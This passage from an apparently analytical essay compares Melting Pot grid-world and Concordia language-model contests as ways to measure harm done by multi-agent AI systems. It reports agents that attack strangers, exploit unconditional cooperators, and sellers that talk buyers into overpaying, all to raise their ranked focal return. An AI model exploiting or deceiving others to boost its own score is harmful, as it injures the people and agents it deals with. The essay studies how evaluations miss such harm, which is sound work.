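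Higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance, so they did especially well in scenarios that made no prosocial demands. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

There are reasons to be cautious about this. The researchers drew ability profiles only for entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well, and several of those entries came from the same team. Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios. The seven "prosocial" labels include being a visitor and being under time pressure, neither of which is a form of kindness.

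The model also leaves out which substrate an entry was playing. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and badly in others. If their best substrates happened to have few labels, the model would give them a high base chance just because they were good at those particular games.

The reanalysis uses only focal returns, which is the greater limitation for a study of harm. A high base chance could come from an agent that attacks its neighbours or from one that picks apples on its own. The finding is consistent with the attacks in Territory: Rooms, but it doesn't show that other players lost anything.

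### Beams and sentences compared

The table compares what evaluators can learn from the two kinds of simulation.

| Question | Grid-world games | Concordia simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Is a harmful act a discrete event? | A beam shot is. Overharvesting and free-riding build up over many steps. | A sale or a refusal to strike is, once the game master has ruled on it. Pressure and deceit can extend over a whole conversation. |
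| Does the record identify the victim? | The program can log who hit whom, but beam-use rate and peace leave the victim out. | The transcript usually names the victim. The contest's scores do not. |
| Does it give the size of the loss? | Yes, in points or time-out steps, though harm still requires a baseline. | Yes for money and other payoffs, again with a baseline. No for insults. |
| Is it cheap to swap in a reference agent? | Running one is cheap, but training a new one is expensive. | A new one needs no training, but every run needs many language-model calls. |
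| Are lies and threats visible? | No, because there is no speech. Agents can still feint and signal. | Yes, but proving a lie also requires the speaker's private information. |
| How noisy are repeated runs? | Chance affects each episode, but evaluators can afford thousands. | Agents' replies and the game master's rulings both vary, and some rulings are wrong. |
| What is the evidence of intent? | Conduct under changed incentives, hand-written rules and training rewards. | Conduct under changed incentives, private plans and stated reasons, which are generated text. |

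#### The case for counting beams

Two evaluators with the same grid-world log will always agree on how many times an agent fired, but they may disagree on whether a sentence was a promise or a seller was unfair. Trait ratings from a judge model add further errors. A grid-world program also applies its rules the same way every time, whereas a game master can record that a buyer accepted a price she never agreed to.

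Evaluators measure harm by running a scenario twice, once with each agent, so it matters that runs take little compute. The Melting Pot contest gave each focal agent one virtual processor and 3 gigabytes of memory, and in the development phase four episodes of a scenario had to finish within 15 minutes. Under that limit, a full set of 4,080 episodes takes at most about 11 days on one machine, and far less on several.

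The Melting Pot contest ran so many episodes that the 95% confidence intervals for its top 12 teams hardly overlapped. In Concordia's first phase, only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. The contests used different statistics and had different entrants, so language may not explain the difference. The Melting Pot scores were also much closer together when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the runs.

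Melting Pot includes some of the agents needed to study harm. Its public scenarios for the Prisoner's Dilemma include one where the focal agent visits unconditional cooperators and another where it visits players who defect permanently after one betrayal. Running the same focal agent in both would give a rough version of the swap test for exploitation.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) also describes "exploiters", agents trained directly on a test scenario to maximise their own return. The researchers used them to estimate the highest achievable focal return. Recording the background return in the same runs would show how the most profitable known behaviour affects the other players.

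#### The case against

Grid-world measures of harm are precise only for acts that the designers made into events. In the apple famine, the agents ruined each other by doing what the game rewarded, and neither beam-use rate nor peace captured that harm. Background return would capture it, but the evaluator would then have to choose a baseline, as in Concordia.

A plain count of shots also combines self-defence with attacks. When both players in Gathering are aggressive, they typically take turns removing each other, and both have high beam-use rates no matter who started it. In the Melting Pot contest, agents from the team monkey_king waited behind a broken wall and shot the intruder who came through. Later in the same episode, they broke into other players' rooms and attacked the occupants.

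An evaluator can separate them by recording who fired first and whose room it was, since both are available in the program. Other cases remain ambiguous. Agapiou and colleagues write that players in Allelopathic Harvest can use the beam either to punish others or to compete for berries. The first hit freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target and deducts 10 points, the value of five of its favourite berries, whether the target was a freeloader or only a rival.

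Grid-world agents also have few actions to choose from. There are eight in Gathering and ten in Allelopathic Harvest, and each game's designers have already decided which one is hostile. A Concordia agent can attempt anything it can put into words, including a lie or a threat that no designer thought of. This freedom is the strongest reason to accept the extra trouble of interpreting text, because people will deal with language-model agents through conversation.

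A reference agent can also require a lot of computation in a grid world. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their baseline agents for a billion steps, and an agent trained for one substrate may not work in another because the observations and actions can differ. A random agent needs no training but can be an odd standard for comparison. In one cooking scenario, it outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the competent background agents' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

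#### What each shows about intent

Leibo and colleagues say that their Gathering agents model only behaviour that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation. The agents give no reasons for shooting, but the experiment shows that they shot less often as apples became more plentiful. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the agents that gave most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack. This is good evidence that competition for apples drove the shooting, rather than a general tendency to fire at others.

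Evaluators can do the same with language-model agents by changing the payoffs, and can read the agents' private plans as weaker evidence. In the Melting Pot contest, the best evidence of intent came from the choices of the people who built the agents, which can be read without a theory of what goes on inside the agent. The winning team wrote rules that made its agents approach strangers and attack them, and Tess-v1's reward function rewarded kills.

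### Victims missing from both rankings

The Concordia and Melting Pot contests both ranked entries by focal return, which leaves out the background agents' returns, so an entry could raise its score by harming them. In Concordia, a seller raises his score by talking a trusting buyer into paying too much. In Melting Pot's Territory: Rooms, an agent can raise its score by eliminating a stranger and taking its walls. The Melting Pot agents could not speak, so this flaw does not depend on language.

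This is easy to calculate in Gift Refinements, another game in the suite. When a player gives away a raw token, the recipient gets three better ones, each worth 1 point. If the recipient gives one back, it turns into three again, so the original giver ends up with 3 points and the recipient with 2. Compared with a reference agent that reciprocates, a focal recipient that keeps everything raises its own return from 2 to 3, lowers the giver's from 3 to 0, and lowers the total from 5 to 3.

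In one Melting Pot 2.0 scenario, a background agent gives tokens away whether or not anyone reciprocates. According to the scenario's description, at least one focal player should take advantage of this: "No need to reciprocate the gifts, as the bot will not stop gifting." The contest did not use this substrate, but its public scenarios included unconditional cooperators, who are just as easy to exploit.

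Agapiou and colleagues defend focal return as a clear measure that works across the whole suite, unlike total return, which is always zero in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. That is a fair argument against ranking by total return, but researchers could still report background return alongside focal return without running extra episodes.

Trivedi and colleagues recommended that future work study the effect on background agents. They also said their lessons would apply directly to the next year's contest, which used language-model agents in Concordia. However, the report on that contest left out the background agents' returns.
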